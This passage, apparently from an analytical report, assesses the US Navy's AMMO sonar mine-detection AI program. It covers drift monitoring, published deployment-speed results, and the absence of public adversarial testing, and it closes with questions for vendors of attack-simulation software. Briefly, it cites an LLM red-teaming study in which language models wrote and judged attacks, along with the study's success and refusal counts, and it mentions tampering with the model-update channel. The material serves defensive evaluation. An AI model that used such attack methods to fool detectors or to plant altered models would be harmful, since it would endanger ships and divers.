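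$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Suppose the training images show 70 percent sand, 20 percent rock and 10 percent debris, and the new area has 20, 30 and 50 percent. $D$ is then 0.5, a clear sign that the model needs retraining. (Fiddler's patented method may differ from this one.)

The published results are mostly about speed. The Navy figures below come from Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* and from officials Bloomberg interviewed in 2024.

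| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Time to deploy a model to the drones | From 6 months to 6 days |
| Time to retrain a model | From 12 months to 6 days |
| Time to search the seabed | Cut in half |
| Sailors needed on a mission | 10 fewer |
| Length of a mission | 2 days shorter |
| Share of mines found, and false alarms | Not given |
| Resistance to attack | Not given |

Delivering a model to the drone in six days doesn't necessarily make it better at finding mines. The halved search time is the closest of these figures to an operational result, but it comes from the project's own officials, and a faster search could also miss more mines.

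The public accounts of AMMO don't mention attack testing. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* and *Arize Ai — AMMO* both give "adversarial activity" as a reason for quick retraining, but the work they list is monitoring, analysis and retraining. Fiddler AI names three phases of government acceptance testing: functionality, security posture and automated deployment. "Security posture" most likely refers to how well the installed software protects itself. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* promises model security without describing any attack on a model. The Navy may have run such attacks in secret, but AMMO provides no public evidence that an attack-simulation product works on sonar.

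Monitoring can't replace an attack test either. One disguised mine among 5,000 images changes $D$ by at most 0.0002, too little to trigger any useful alarm. Software can also flag single images that look unusual, but a mine made to resemble a rock would be grouped with ordinary images. If sailors review only the images in which the model found something, the missed mine will go unnoticed until a ship or diver encounters it.

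Fast retraining helps against an enemy's trick once someone has noticed it. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. At that speed, a new coating that fools the model would stop working much sooner. But the Navy now sends updates to drones remotely when they surface, so it also has to protect that channel from intruders, who could use it to deliver an altered model.

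AMMO shows that enterprise software can carry over to sonar for jobs that don't depend on how sound travels, such as comparing embeddings. Inventing a realistic disguise for a mine does depend on it. The transfer still required government money and other companies' models. Bloomberg reported a ceiling of $7.5 million for the five firms' contracts. Domino then received $16.5 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. As Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains, some of that money pays for uses beyond mines, so it isn't the price of adapting one tool to one sensor.

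### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can put the following questions to any vendor. Each belongs to one of the four conditions of coverage.

1. *Reach:* What does the software send to our model, and which parts of the answer does it read? For a detector, the reply has to include the position of every box. For a radio model, it has to include paired samples.
2. *Reach:* Does any part of the test depend on an outside service? In the Llama Scout study, the language models that wrote and judged the attacks came from an external provider, which a secret network would block.
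3. *Realism:* For each successful attack, what would an enemy have to build, play or transmit, and where would they have to put it? "Change these 4,000 pixels" is an answer only for an intruder on the network.
4. *Realism:* Which simulator turns that object or signal into our sensor's data, and who has checked it against real recordings?
5. *Scoring:* What exactly counts as a success? Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85 percent, yet they class 253 of their 674 attacks as refusals. The 85 percent matches the 573 attacks that produced a finding of any severity, including 152 rated low.
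6. *Scoring:* Can we set the harm first and have the software search for ways to cause it? Microsoft's team recommends starting from the impact. A navy would want missed mines counted separately from false alarms, and moored mines separately from those on the seabed, since the Defense Innovation Unit notes that the two types pose different detection problems.
7. *Scoring:* How often does a random patch, reflector or noise of the same size succeed?
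8. *Prediction:* On which sensor has anyone compared your results with a field trial, how many trials were there, and did the models rank in the same order? A vendor with no such comparison can still offer to help run one.
9. *Prediction:* How long does a full test take? If the customer replaces its model every six days and the test takes two weeks, the report will always describe a model that is no longer in use.
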